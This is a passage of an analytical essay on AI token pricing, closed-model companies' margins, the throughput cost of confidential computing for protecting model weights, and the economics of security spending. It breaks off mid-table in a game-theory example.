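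The proxy can also understate the use of open-weight models. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. A company that pays for Cursor uses a model derived from an open-weight one without appearing in Ramp's count, as does a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines. Because Ramp counts firms, a small bakery also counts as much as a software company with thousands of agents.

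Some heavy users have already moved work to cheaper models. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, quotes Lindy, a maker of AI assistants, as saying that it saved millions of dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek V4. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that sending suitable requests to cheaper models had in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grew exponentially. These are anecdotes from companies that were pleased with the result, but Coinbase's approach requires only that a cheap model can handle some of a customer's work, and the customer can keep buying a closed model for the rest.

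Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would have pushed prices down even without open-weight models. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to both the price war between the two companies and cheap open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's effective price on Ramp fell 38% to 48 cents per million tokens between 1 August and early September. The average across both companies was 68 cents in Ramp's September figures, so Anthropic's price must have been higher. Still, 43.8% of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic in August, compared with 39.8% for OpenAI. Many buyers evidently thought Anthropic's models were worth the extra money, though some of the price difference may be because its customers buy more of the expensive models.

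Whether a closed-model company can pass on the cost of securing its weights depends on who it competes with. Other closed-model companies also have weights to guard, so a cost they all bear can be passed on in their prices. Open-weight hosts don't have this cost. Where their prices limit what a closed-model company can charge, the company has to pay for security out of the premium it earns for having a better model, even if every other closed-model company bears the same cost. In 2026 this was a serious constraint on models like Luna and a weak one on models like Opus. The second premise is right about competition in general, but it overstates how much of that competition comes from open-weight hosts at the expensive end of the market.

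### What the companies' accounts reveal

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether prices fell faster than serving costs in 2026, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a serving margin. But Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it prepared to go public. On 2 November, it added its results for the third quarter of 2026 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table gives revenue and operating results from that filing and the earlier one. Sacra supplies the third-quarter computing expense and the ratios for the second and third quarters, and the remaining figures are calculated from its totals.

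| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure expense | about $3.4 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Revenue divided by that expense | about 1.4 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Sacra warns that the ratio is not a gross margin, because the expense includes computing for work other than answering customers, such as training new models. A company that trains more in one quarter will have a lower ratio even if it earns as much per token as before. The fall from 2.08 to 1.72 is therefore weak evidence about serving margins.

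Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on expensive computing. It said it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic did not say how much more. If all $5.0 billion is included in the computing expense, the ratio would have stayed at 2.08 had that capacity cost about a third less. Anthropic's explanation could therefore account for the whole decline if short-term capacity cost roughly 50% more than long-term capacity, which is plausible in a tight market.

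Lower prices had a smaller effect. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that sum back would raise the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78. This may overstate the effect, since some customers would have bought fewer tokens at the old prices.

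But Anthropic made its largest price cuts in the last month of the third quarter. It lowered the price of Fable's cached input on 1 September and released Opus 5.5 with nine days of the quarter left. The full effect of these changes will appear only in the fourth-quarter results.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing expense. In the first nine months of 2025, revenue was $2.5 billion and computing expense was $4.4 billion, a ratio of 0.58. In the same months of 2026, the ratio was 1.77. Quality-adjusted prices fell throughout, yet each dollar spent on computing brought in three times as much revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that cheaper tokens steadily reduce the leading companies' margins.

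Nolan also reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Because revenue grew, adjusted profit still rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, which left more money for fixed expenses such as a security team.

OpenAI's finances are known only through press accounts of what it told investors. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while revenue grew by around 50%. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, adds that the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. The adjusted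 loss excludes stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

OpenAI thus lost less on each dollar of revenue in the same quarter that it cut Luna's price by 80%. This does not show that the cuts paid for themselves, because revenue also includes subscriptions and advertising, and the loss includes research and training. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, so the adjusted loss still grew in dollar terms. OpenAI would lose money even with a healthy serving margin, and investors cover the loss.

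### The cost of renting GPUs

While token prices fell in 2026, the price of renting a GPU went up. Phillips infers that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, and by a growing amount. That goes further than the two price trends allow, because the cost of a token depends on how many tokens a machine produces as well as on its rent:

cost per token = rent per hour / tokens per hour

If the rent for a node rose by 25% and better software let it produce 50% more tokens, DeepSeek's cost of about 30 cents per million output tokens would fall to 25 cents. If the software stayed the same, the cost would rise to 37.5 cents. OpenAI's savings on Sol and Anthropic's smaller computing needs for Opus 5.5 are efficiency gains like those in the first case, and cached input adds to them. Nobody has published enough data to show whether these gains outweighed the increase in rents across the industry.

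Rising GPU rents also suggest that some companies still expect to make money from them. If every use lost money at current token prices, companies would stop competing to rent GPUs and rents would fall. This is only partly reassuring, because much of the demand comes from companies that train models with investors' money and do not need this year's token revenue to cover the rent.

Higher rents affect open-weight hosts too. A host that rents by the month has to raise its prices or lose money. If it raises them, the cap on closed sellers also rises. In the earlier inequality, *h* goes up. A closed seller with GPUs on a long contract at an old price then benefits, because its own *c* has not changed. Anthropic was in the opposite position for part of its capacity in the third quarter, when it had to buy quickly in an expensive market to keep up with demand.

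### Whether volume, new models and lower costs restore margins

Optimists reply that falling prices hurt closed-model companies only temporarily, because cheaper tokens attract more customers, better models can be sold at new premiums, and serving costs keep falling. Each of these can help a closed-model company under certain conditions, which the events of 2026 tested.

For most of 2026, growth in volume more than made up for lower prices, and closed sellers shared in the gains. Total spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold from January to November, when closed sellers received nearly three-quarters of it. Their revenue there therefore grew at least about sixfold, even if they had received all of the spending in January. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which also routes requests to models, in which the cost per token fell to 43% of its April level while total spending increased.

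Slower spending growth in the autumn weakens this reply. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that spending on large models grew 8% in November, compared with 40% in October, although token use rose 79%.

Slow growth is especially risky for a company that has committed to buying computing in advance. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sacra. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total about $68 billion. Anthropic expects much of this capacity to replace its expensive short-term computing, which would lower its unit costs, but the saving depends on having enough paying customers to use the capacity.

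A better model can restore the lead that lets a closed-model company charge more than the open-weight price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to the quality of its models relative to its rivals' models, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. On this view, the next strong release could reverse the slowdown.

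However, buyers do not always pay for the best model. Fable 5 was the strongest model on the market when Anthropic launched it, but it cost businesses about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and few thought the difference was worth the money. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* treated this as a new upper limit on what businesses would spend and estimated that open-weight models were only a few months behind. By late September, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, which Woolf considers better than Fable 5.1. For the agent in the table, Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much as Fable. Customers received most of the benefit of that advance, as the second premise predicts.

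Falling costs help a closed-model company's margin only to the extent that rivals can't match them or customers keep paying more for its better models. Software methods spread between companies, and any company that can get cheaper GPUs benefits from them. Google has a more durable advantage because it designs its own chips and serves its models on them. Microsoft plans to introduce its third inference chip in 2027. If a company rents the same hardware as its rivals, competition may force it to pass each saving on to customers within months.

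Futurum Group reports that Anthropic expected its gross margin to rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028, on revenue of $70 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was already close to that figure, so the sales forecast was far too low. The forecast also predates the summer's price cuts, and investors can't check the margin projection because Anthropic has not published its gross margin.

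## What security adds to the cost of serving a model

The argument's third premise is that security costs are large relative to the margin that competition leaves. Outsiders have measured only one of these costs well, the slowdown from confidential computing, which protects weights while a machine is using them and which RAND's scale introduces at SL4. Estimates of the slowdown range from almost nothing to about half of a server's output, and most of the difference comes from software that a seller can fix. The remaining costs come from people, buildings and slower work, and hardly anyone has estimated them.

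### How a protected GPU server works

On an ordinary rented server, each customer's programs run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. The owner's software that runs these virtual machines, called a hypervisor, can read everything in their memory, including a model's weights.

Confidential computing uses hardware to block the server owner's access. In most of the published tests, an Intel feature called TDX encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The GPU starts in a protected mode that blocks outside access to its memory, and the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200. Its newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300, also encrypt the traffic between GPUs.

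Attestation controls who gets the key to the weights. The weights arrive on the server encrypted, without the key. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor and the GPU each produce a signed report on their own state and software. The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a checking service compares the reports with known good values, and the developer can release the decryption key if the reports match. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over the encrypted link into the GPU's memory, where they stay while the server runs. The machine's owner can still switch it off but cannot read the weights from it.

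Attestation proves only which software is running. If that software has a function that exports the weights, a thief who can call it can steal them without breaking the encryption, so the developer also has to strip the software down and check it. The hardware also has known physical weaknesses, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

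### Where the time goes

Calculations inside a protected GPU run at almost full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed on a protected B300. The delays arise when data or commands pass from one chip to another.

A GPU normally reads data directly from the processor's memory. In protected mode it cannot, because that memory belongs to the encrypted virtual machine. Instead, the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

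Confidential computing also slows the short commands that the processor sends to the GPU, often hundreds for each step of decode, the stage that writes the answer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one command took 3.45 microseconds on an unprotected B200 and 15.7 microseconds on a protected one. With a 9-billion-parameter model handling eight requests at a time, each decode step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The extra 2.28 milliseconds is about what 190 commands would add at 12 extra microseconds each.

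If protection adds a fixed delay *d* to a step that used to last *t*, the share of throughput lost is

*L* = *d* / (*t* + *d*)

In this test *L* was 34%. A larger batch lengthens each step but needs few extra commands, so *t* grows while *d* barely changes. If the step had lasted 15 milliseconds with the same delay, *L* would have been 13%. Software can also shrink *d* by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a simulated decode step, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

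Returning the answer causes another delay. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen token to the processor, which schedules the next step. An unprotected server makes this copy in the background while the GPU keeps working. In protected mode, the copy blocks the scheduler, and the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. Khan and colleagues measured a loss of 34% to 39% from this on one B200 running standard software. When they moved the copy to a separate software thread and made some smaller changes, the loss was only about 1% for a larger model on one B200.

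A large model has to run on several GPUs, which exchange partial results many times for every token. On Blackwell, encryption takes 10% to 18% of the bandwidth of the links between them. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange. Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt these links, had nearly the same delay, so Verma and Drean attribute it to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware. A seller cannot rewrite that firmware, but it can split the model across fewer GPUs. Khan and colleagues used four GPUs instead of eight for a 229-billion-parameter model, which cut the performance loss from about 3% to 1.5%. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight.

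Loading a model is also slow, because all the weights must cross the encrypted link. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a protected B300 with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with their own. Slow loading matters to a seller that restarts machines often or switches them between models.

### What the benchmarks found

In early tests on Hopper, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*) found a performance loss below 7% for most typical queries and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter model. But they tested one GPU at a time, so their results exclude any loss from traffic between GPUs.

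*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 handled 45% to 70% more requests with confidential computing off than with it on. The GPU switched between three small models, and confidential computing slowed every reload. Once a model was in memory, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. A company that sells a popular model keeps it loaded all day, so it would avoid most of this slowdown.

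The reported size of a slowdown also depends on whether the difference in throughput is divided by the protected or the unprotected server's throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) divides by the protected server's throughput and reports gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for one with 30 billion. Dividing by the unprotected server's throughput, as most of the other studies do, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. The smaller figure, *L*, is the share of output a seller loses, and the larger one, *L*/(1 − *L*), is the extra capacity it needs to make up for the loss.

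The table converts the main results to *L*.

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | one H100 or H200 | 8 to 70 billion parameters, one request at a time | 0% to 9% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | one H100 | three small models taking turns | 31% to 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | 7 and 30 billion parameters, fixed request rate | 15.0% and 17.5% |
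| Yin and Wang | one B300 | 26 to 35 billion parameters, standard software | 13% to 27% |
| Yin and Wang | one B300 | 120 billion parameters, few requests | 1% |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, standard software | 48% with one request, 30% with 32 |
| Khan and colleagues | one B200 | 8 billion parameters, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Khan and colleagues | four or eight B200s | 229 billion parameters, modified software | 1.5% and 3% |
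| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397 billion parameters, modified software | 1% to 7.5% |

Most of the disagreement among the Blackwell results comes from software. Yin and Wang got their high figures with vLLM, as did Verma and Drean. vLLM is a popular serving program whose developers had not adapted it to protected mode. The low multi-GPU figures from NVIDIA and from Khan and colleagues come from SGLang, a rival program, modified to keep the GPU busy.

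Yin and Wang's experiments support this explanation. By default, vLLM prepares the next step before the previous results have come back, which saves time on an unprotected server but wastes it on a protected one. When Yin and Wang turned this feature off on a protected server, a 27-billion-parameter model sped up from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. An unprotected server with the feature on reached 4,522, so the loss fell from 21% to 9%. A patch of about 30 lines reduced the loss to 8% under heavier load, but they lost access to the hardware before they could repeat that test.

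The loss also depends on load. On standard software, it shrinks as simultaneous requests increase, because they share the fixed delays. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for larger batches and longer prompts on an H200. On the modified software, Khan and colleagues found that the loss grew with more requests, from close to zero with up to eight to a plateau of about 5% with 64 or more, because traffic between GPUs was the main overhead left. Answer length made a bigger difference. The same eight-GPU server lost 14% when answers were 256 tokens long and 1% when they were 2,048 tokens long, since most of the traffic that slows the server occurs while the model reads the prompt.

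Yin and Wang's 1% result is weak evidence about a busy seller, because they sent the server so few requests that the delays fell when it would otherwise have been idle.

Faster chips can make the problem worse. With the same software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, and 26% on the B300. The B300 did the calculations faster, but transfers between chips did not speed up to match. Engineers are working on hardware that encrypts data at the chip's edge and needs no bounce buffer. NVIDIA's sales page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, promises near-normal speed across a rack of 72 next-generation Rubin GPUs, but a benchmark still needs to confirm this.

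Commercial interest does not explain the pattern. NVIDIA has a reason to report low figures, but so do Yin and Wang of Phala and Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, because both companies sell protected serving. Both pairs still published large losses.

A leading developer writes or adapts its own serving software, so the low figures are a better guide to its likely loss than the high ones. Verma and Drean still suggest planning for a 25% to 30% loss on busy Blackwell servers, which seems right for a small host running unmodified standard software.

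These low figures may still understate the overhead for a large fleet in 2026. The average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens in October, while the longest prompts that Khan and colleagues tested had about 32,000. Much of an agent's input is also cached. If the seller keeps the cache in CPU memory, the cached data has to cross the encrypted link each time the agent sends another request. Yin and Wang found that this raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds on a small model, although turning off the same vLLM feature brought it back to 413. Protected mode also blocks the fastest way of moving data between GPUs in different machines. Operators that run prefill and decode on separate pools of machines depend on such transfers, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how much performance these operators would lose.

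A developer also has to protect the weights during training, when they are equally worth stealing. Khan and colleagues found that training on eight GPUs took 10% to 13% longer in protected mode. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18% to 32%.

### From lost throughput to lost margin

A protected server costs the same to rent but produces fewer tokens. If it loses a share *L* of its throughput, the cost per token rises from *c* to *c*/(1 − *L*).

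If serving a million tokens costs 50 cents, a 5% loss of throughput raises the cost to 52.6 cents, and a 20% loss raises it to 62.5 cents. The effect on the serving margin depends on the price charged for the tokens.

| Price per million tokens | No protection | 5% of throughput lost | 20% of throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| $0.60 | 16.7% | 12.3% | −4.2% |

Protection adds the same cost in both rows. At a price of $1.00, the seller makes a 50-cent profit on serving, and the 2.6 cents added by a 5% loss takes about a twentieth of it. At 60 cents the profit is only 10 cents, and the same 2.6 cents takes more than a quarter of it. A 20% loss adds 12.5 cents, which is a quarter of the profit at $1.00 and more than the entire profit at 60 cents.

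For any starting margin *m*, the new margin is

1 − (1 − *m*)/(1 − *L*)

This reaches zero when *L* equals *m*. A seller with a 50% margin could lose half its throughput before serving tokens at a loss, while a seller with a 10% margin could lose only a tenth.

On these numbers, the third premise is weak for a leading developer with well-tuned software. If a developer with a 50% margin loses 3% of its throughput, its margin falls by about 1.5 percentage points. The premise is much stronger for a company with a thin margin, and stronger still if that company has not tuned its software.

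According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had bought unprotected servers, and switching on protection had cut their throughput by 3%, replacing the lost capacity would have cost about $305 million. With a 20% cut, it would have cost about $2.5 billion, roughly the company's adjusted operating profit for the quarter. On these assumptions, a developer of that size could save more than $2 billion a quarter by adapting its software. The real cost would differ, because the total includes training and because Anthropic also rents from Google, whose own chips these benchmarks do not cover. Anthropic may also have protected some of its servers already.

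### When chips are scarce

This arithmetic holds only if the seller can rent more machines to replace the lost output. GPU rents rose in 2026, and a seller that needs capacity quickly may not find any. If it can't, it pays the same rent as before and turns customers away, so it loses the full price of each token it can't serve instead of the cost of serving that token on another machine.

If protection reduces output by 5%, the seller that charges $1.00 and has a unit cost of 50 cents loses 5 cents of revenue for every million tokens its machines could produce without protection. Renting replacement machines would have cost 2.6 cents. With a 20% reduction, it loses 20 cents instead of paying 12.5. In general, a seller with price *p*, unit cost *c* and fractional output loss *L* loses *Lp* when machines are scarce, and would otherwise pay *cL*/(1 − *L*) for replacements. Scarcity therefore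 multiplies the cost of protection by *p*(1 − *L*)/*c*, which is 1.9 for the 5% loss.

The multiplier can be much larger when each machine earns far more than it costs. NVIDIA advertises that a $5 million server system can generate $75 million in token revenue. If that were true, losing 5% of output would forfeit $3.75 million in revenue, while buying 5.3% more hardware to replace it would cost about $263,000. The advertised revenue is a vendor's best case and assumes a buyer for every token. Even so, the potential revenue loss explains why a manager with customers waiting might hesitate to turn on protection when the hardware cost looks trivial.

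A chip shortage partly reverses the effect of falling prices, because the tokens a seller fails to sell are worth less when prices are lower. At 60 cents per million tokens, the seller in the example forgoes only 3 cents for a 5% loss. A company with a wider margin gives up more revenue in a shortage, but it also has more profit left.

Lost throughput costs a seller almost nothing at quiet times, when its machines have spare capacity. The seller needs to know the loss at its busiest hour, because measuring only at quiet times would lead it to buy too few machines. Wang and colleagues found that their 30-billion-parameter model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests on a protected H100 and about 40 on an unprotected one.

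### People, buildings and slower work

Confidential computing is one of dozens of measures at SL4, and benchmarks do not capture most of the others. RAND expects two independent security layers between an attacker and the weights at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

At SL3, most of the cost is for staff and contractors. The company keeps the weights on dedicated machines, watches for disloyal employees and hires an elite outside team, with access to the design and code, to attack its systems. Many of the simpler measures, those in SL1 and SL2, are already standard good practice at companies outside AI.

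SL4 also requires dedicated devices on every external connection and limits on outgoing data that are enforced in hardware. The company's security team must be able to find unreported software flaws and have the authority to resist other departments. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than SL3 does.

The SL5 Standard, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead. It calls for buildings that follow US government rules for rooms holding secret intelligence, with double-door entrances that let people in one at a time. The machines that handle the weights sit in shielded racks. Data sent over each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, and any transfer too large for the strict limit on outgoing data travels on encrypted physical media. Only staff who have passed the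 deepest vetting may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they must work in pairs.

Securing the supply chain adds delay as well as expense. A company at this level has to inspect components for tampering and fakes and check its suppliers' contractors. It also needs GPUs with protections that today's chips lack. Thiergart and colleagues say these protections take years to develop, so a company has to approach chip makers while they are still designing the chip.

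Security may cost AI companies more in slower work than in guards and construction. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) warned that the strict separation of information in US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies, and doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) see similar problems in protecting the ideas behind models, which are easier to steal than weights because an employee can pass on an idea in a short conversation. At the highest security levels, they expect isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

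Security can also impose costs that nobody bills for, such as revenue lost to delayed releases. If security rules delayed each release by a month, a closed-weight seller would lose a large part of the brief premium it can charge for a better model. Nobody has published a measurement of such a delay, so it could be smaller than critics fear or much larger.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether the most expensive measures are worth it. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures that hurt productivity and collaboration were the most controversial.

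### What nobody has priced

There is no public dollar estimate of what it would cost an AI company to reach SL3 or SL4. The only public figure for SL5 is a rough one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 facilities, and estimates that this would require "tens of billions" in funding.

That figure is a poor guide to the cost of security itself, because it covers whole data centres, including the land, power and chips that any large data centre needs, and Nevo gives no breakdown. As a rough illustration, $30 billion spread over ten years is $3 billion a year before interest and running costs. That would be about 4% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but 60% of revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion a year.

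A larger seller can spread fixed security costs over more tokens. At a price of $1.00 per million tokens, the seller with a 50-cent unit cost and a 5% throughput loss keeps 47.4 cents before fixed costs. Suppose fixed security costs are 10 cents per million tokens, leaving 37.4 cents. If the price drops to 60 cents and volume stays the same, the seller keeps only 7.4 cents before fixed costs and would need to sell 36% more tokens to cover security. If volume doubles, fixed security costs fall to 5 cents per million, leaving 2.4 cents for everything else.

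Growth spreads only some security costs over more tokens. One security team can protect a model however many tokens the company sells, but each new site needs its own guards, shielding and vetted staff. A developer that grows by adding data centres therefore pays some of the "fixed" costs again at each one. A chip shortage may also prevent it from growing at all.

Token revenue may also matter less at SL5 than at the lower levels. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such a company to gain more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so it could have strong reasons to pay for SL5 even if token prices kept falling.

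## Whether thinner margins lead firms to spend less on security

A profit-seeking company should buy any protection that is worth more than it costs, whatever the company's margin. Suppose a security measure costs $10 million a year and prevents an expected $15 million in losses. The company is $5 million better off whether its serving margin is 60% or 6%. If it doesn't have the $10 million, it can borrow it. This is the strongest objection to the argument's fourth premise, that firms with thin margins buy less security.

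The objection holds only under three conditions, which thinner margins can undermine. The expected loss must stay at $15 million, but a company that earns less from its model has less to lose from a theft. The company must also have or be able to raise the $10 million. Finally, it must bear the full loss itself, but it cannot lose more than it owns.

### How much a theft is worth preventing

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a piece of valuable information. An attack comes with probability *t*. Without extra security it succeeds with probability *v*, the information's vulnerability, and costs the company *λ* dollars. The expected loss is therefore *vtλ*. If the company spends *z* on extra security, the attack's chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is

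[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*tλ* − *z*

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security makes the information safer, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum makes it perfectly safe. They also assume that the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 10% chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion.

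The serving margin can affect *λ*, the company's own loss, so the margin's absence from this formula doesn't by itself support the objection. Gordon and Loeb suggest measuring *λ* by the profits from current and future sales that a breach would destroy, and those profits depend on the margin.

The hypothetical seller from earlier sells ten trillion tokens a year at $10 per million and spends $4 per million serving them, so it makes $60 million a year before paying for security. If a theft would cost it a fifth of its sales, it stands to lose $12 million of that a year. If rivals force the price down to $5, its profit drops to $10 million and the same theft would cost it only $2 million a year, so halving the price reduces the loss from a theft by five-sixths.

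For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best level of spending, *z\**, is always below a fixed share of the expected loss:

*z\** < *vtλ*/*e* ≈ 0.368 *vtλ*

Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of taking a model's weights in a given year, and the theft would cost the developer $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the developer should spend at most about $368 million a year on extra security. If cheap rivals reduce the profit at stake so that a theft would cost only $2 billion, the most it should spend drops to about $74 million.

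Actual spending can fall faster or more slowly than the cap. In the simplest version of Gordon and Loeb's first family, *S* is *v*/(*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how effectively money buys security. The best level of spending is then

*z\** = (√(*αvtλ*) − 1)/*α*

or nothing at all if *αvtλ* is 1 or less. The table applies this to the same developer, first where protection is expensive and then where it is cheap. It also assumes that each theft causes $40 billion of external harm, which is damage to people other than the company robbed.

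| Cost of halving the chance of theft | Developer's own loss from a theft | Best spending per year | Remaining chance of theft | Expected external harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $10 billion | $250 million | 5% | $2.0 billion |
| $250 million | $2 billion | nothing | 10% | $4.0 billion |
| $10 million | $10 billion | $90 million | 1% | $0.4 billion |
| $10 million | $2 billion | $35 million | 2.2% | $0.9 billion |

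The developer with less to lose stops buying extra security when protection is expensive, because spending $250 million to halve the risk would reduce its expected losses by only $100 million. It still buys some when protection is cheap, but the expected external harm more than doubles.

In the expensive case, someone who also counted the outsiders' losses would spend about $870 million a year on security if the developer's own loss were $10 billion, and about $775 million if it were $2 billion. The developer, counting only its own loss, would spend too little at $10 billion and nothing at $2 billion.

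This example assumes that competition from cheaper rivals doesn't change the external harm from a theft. If the cheap rival is an open-weight model that is just as useful for a cyberattack, nobody needs to steal the closed model, and the harm from a theft falls along with the developer's profit. The harm stays high if the rival matches the closed model at office work but not at dangerous tasks, or if the rival's weights are also secret. In 2026, price pressure was strongest on small models like GPT-5.6 Luna, whose theft would probably not do the most damage.

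The 37% figure is a poor guide to a frontier developer's security budget. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because few managers would be risk-neutral about them, and a more cautious company would spend more. Their proof also assumes that extra security brings no new fixed costs. A measure that cost $900 million and removed an expected loss of $1 billion would be worth buying, even though its cost far exceeds 37% of that loss. If the expected loss then fell to $200 million, the company would drop the whole measure if it were something that can't be scaled down, such as an isolated data centre. A company with large fixed security costs may therefore keep its security budget intact for years and then cut it sharply.

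The best level of security spending rises and falls with the potential loss. Gordon and Loeb derive this more robust result for any *S* that meets their assumptions, as long as some spending is worthwhile for the company.

In their second family of functions, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company is better off not trying. With a potential loss of $400,000, spending is justified in one of their examples only when the vulnerability lies between roughly 10% and 70%. A developer that doubted, as some RAND experts do, that the most capable states can be stopped might not pay for protection against them, however wide its margin was.

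### Tight cash and unpayable losses

Borrowing to pay for security is harder than borrowing to build a data centre. A lender can inspect a data centre and seize it if the borrower defaults, but it cannot easily check whether a security programme will prevent a theft, and the programme leaves it nothing to seize. A company without reserves may therefore have to pay for security out of current revenue.

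Security then has to compete with other good uses of the money. Suppose a company can earn $3 for each dollar it spends on keeping customers, and save $1.50 in expected losses for each dollar it spends on security. It would do both if it had enough cash, but if it could afford only one, it would spend on customers and put off the security, even though the security is worth more than it costs. The delay is especially tempting because the customers would leave this year, while a theft might never happen.

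Some losses are too large for any company to pay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures if the cost they expect to bear is capped at what they can pay.

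For example, suppose a court holds a company worth $20 billion responsible for $100 billion of damage done with its stolen model. The company loses $20 billion, and the victims or the government absorb the other $80 billion. If thin margins had already reduced the company's value to $5 billion, it would lose only $5 billion. In Gordon and Loeb's formula, *λ* cannot exceed the value of the company, so *λ* falls as the company becomes less profitable. If courts did not hold developers liable for what thieves do, the external harm would not enter the developer's calculation.

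A company close to failing has the strongest incentive to cut security spending. Doing so may keep it in business for a few more months, and if its model weights are stolen, the owners lose a company that was already worth very little.

### When each company gains by skimping

So far each company has decided alone. Competition can lead companies to skimp on security even when they would all be better off if every company paid for it.

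In a hypothetical market, two companies each make $1 billion a year from selling tokens. Strong security costs $200 million. If one company skimps while the other pays, it can undercut its rival and take $300 million of the rival's profit. But each company that skimps makes a damaging theft more likely, which could frighten customers and bring harsh rules for the whole industry. This added risk costs both companies an expected $150 million. The table gives company A's profit first and company B's second, in millions of dollars.

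| | B pays for security | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
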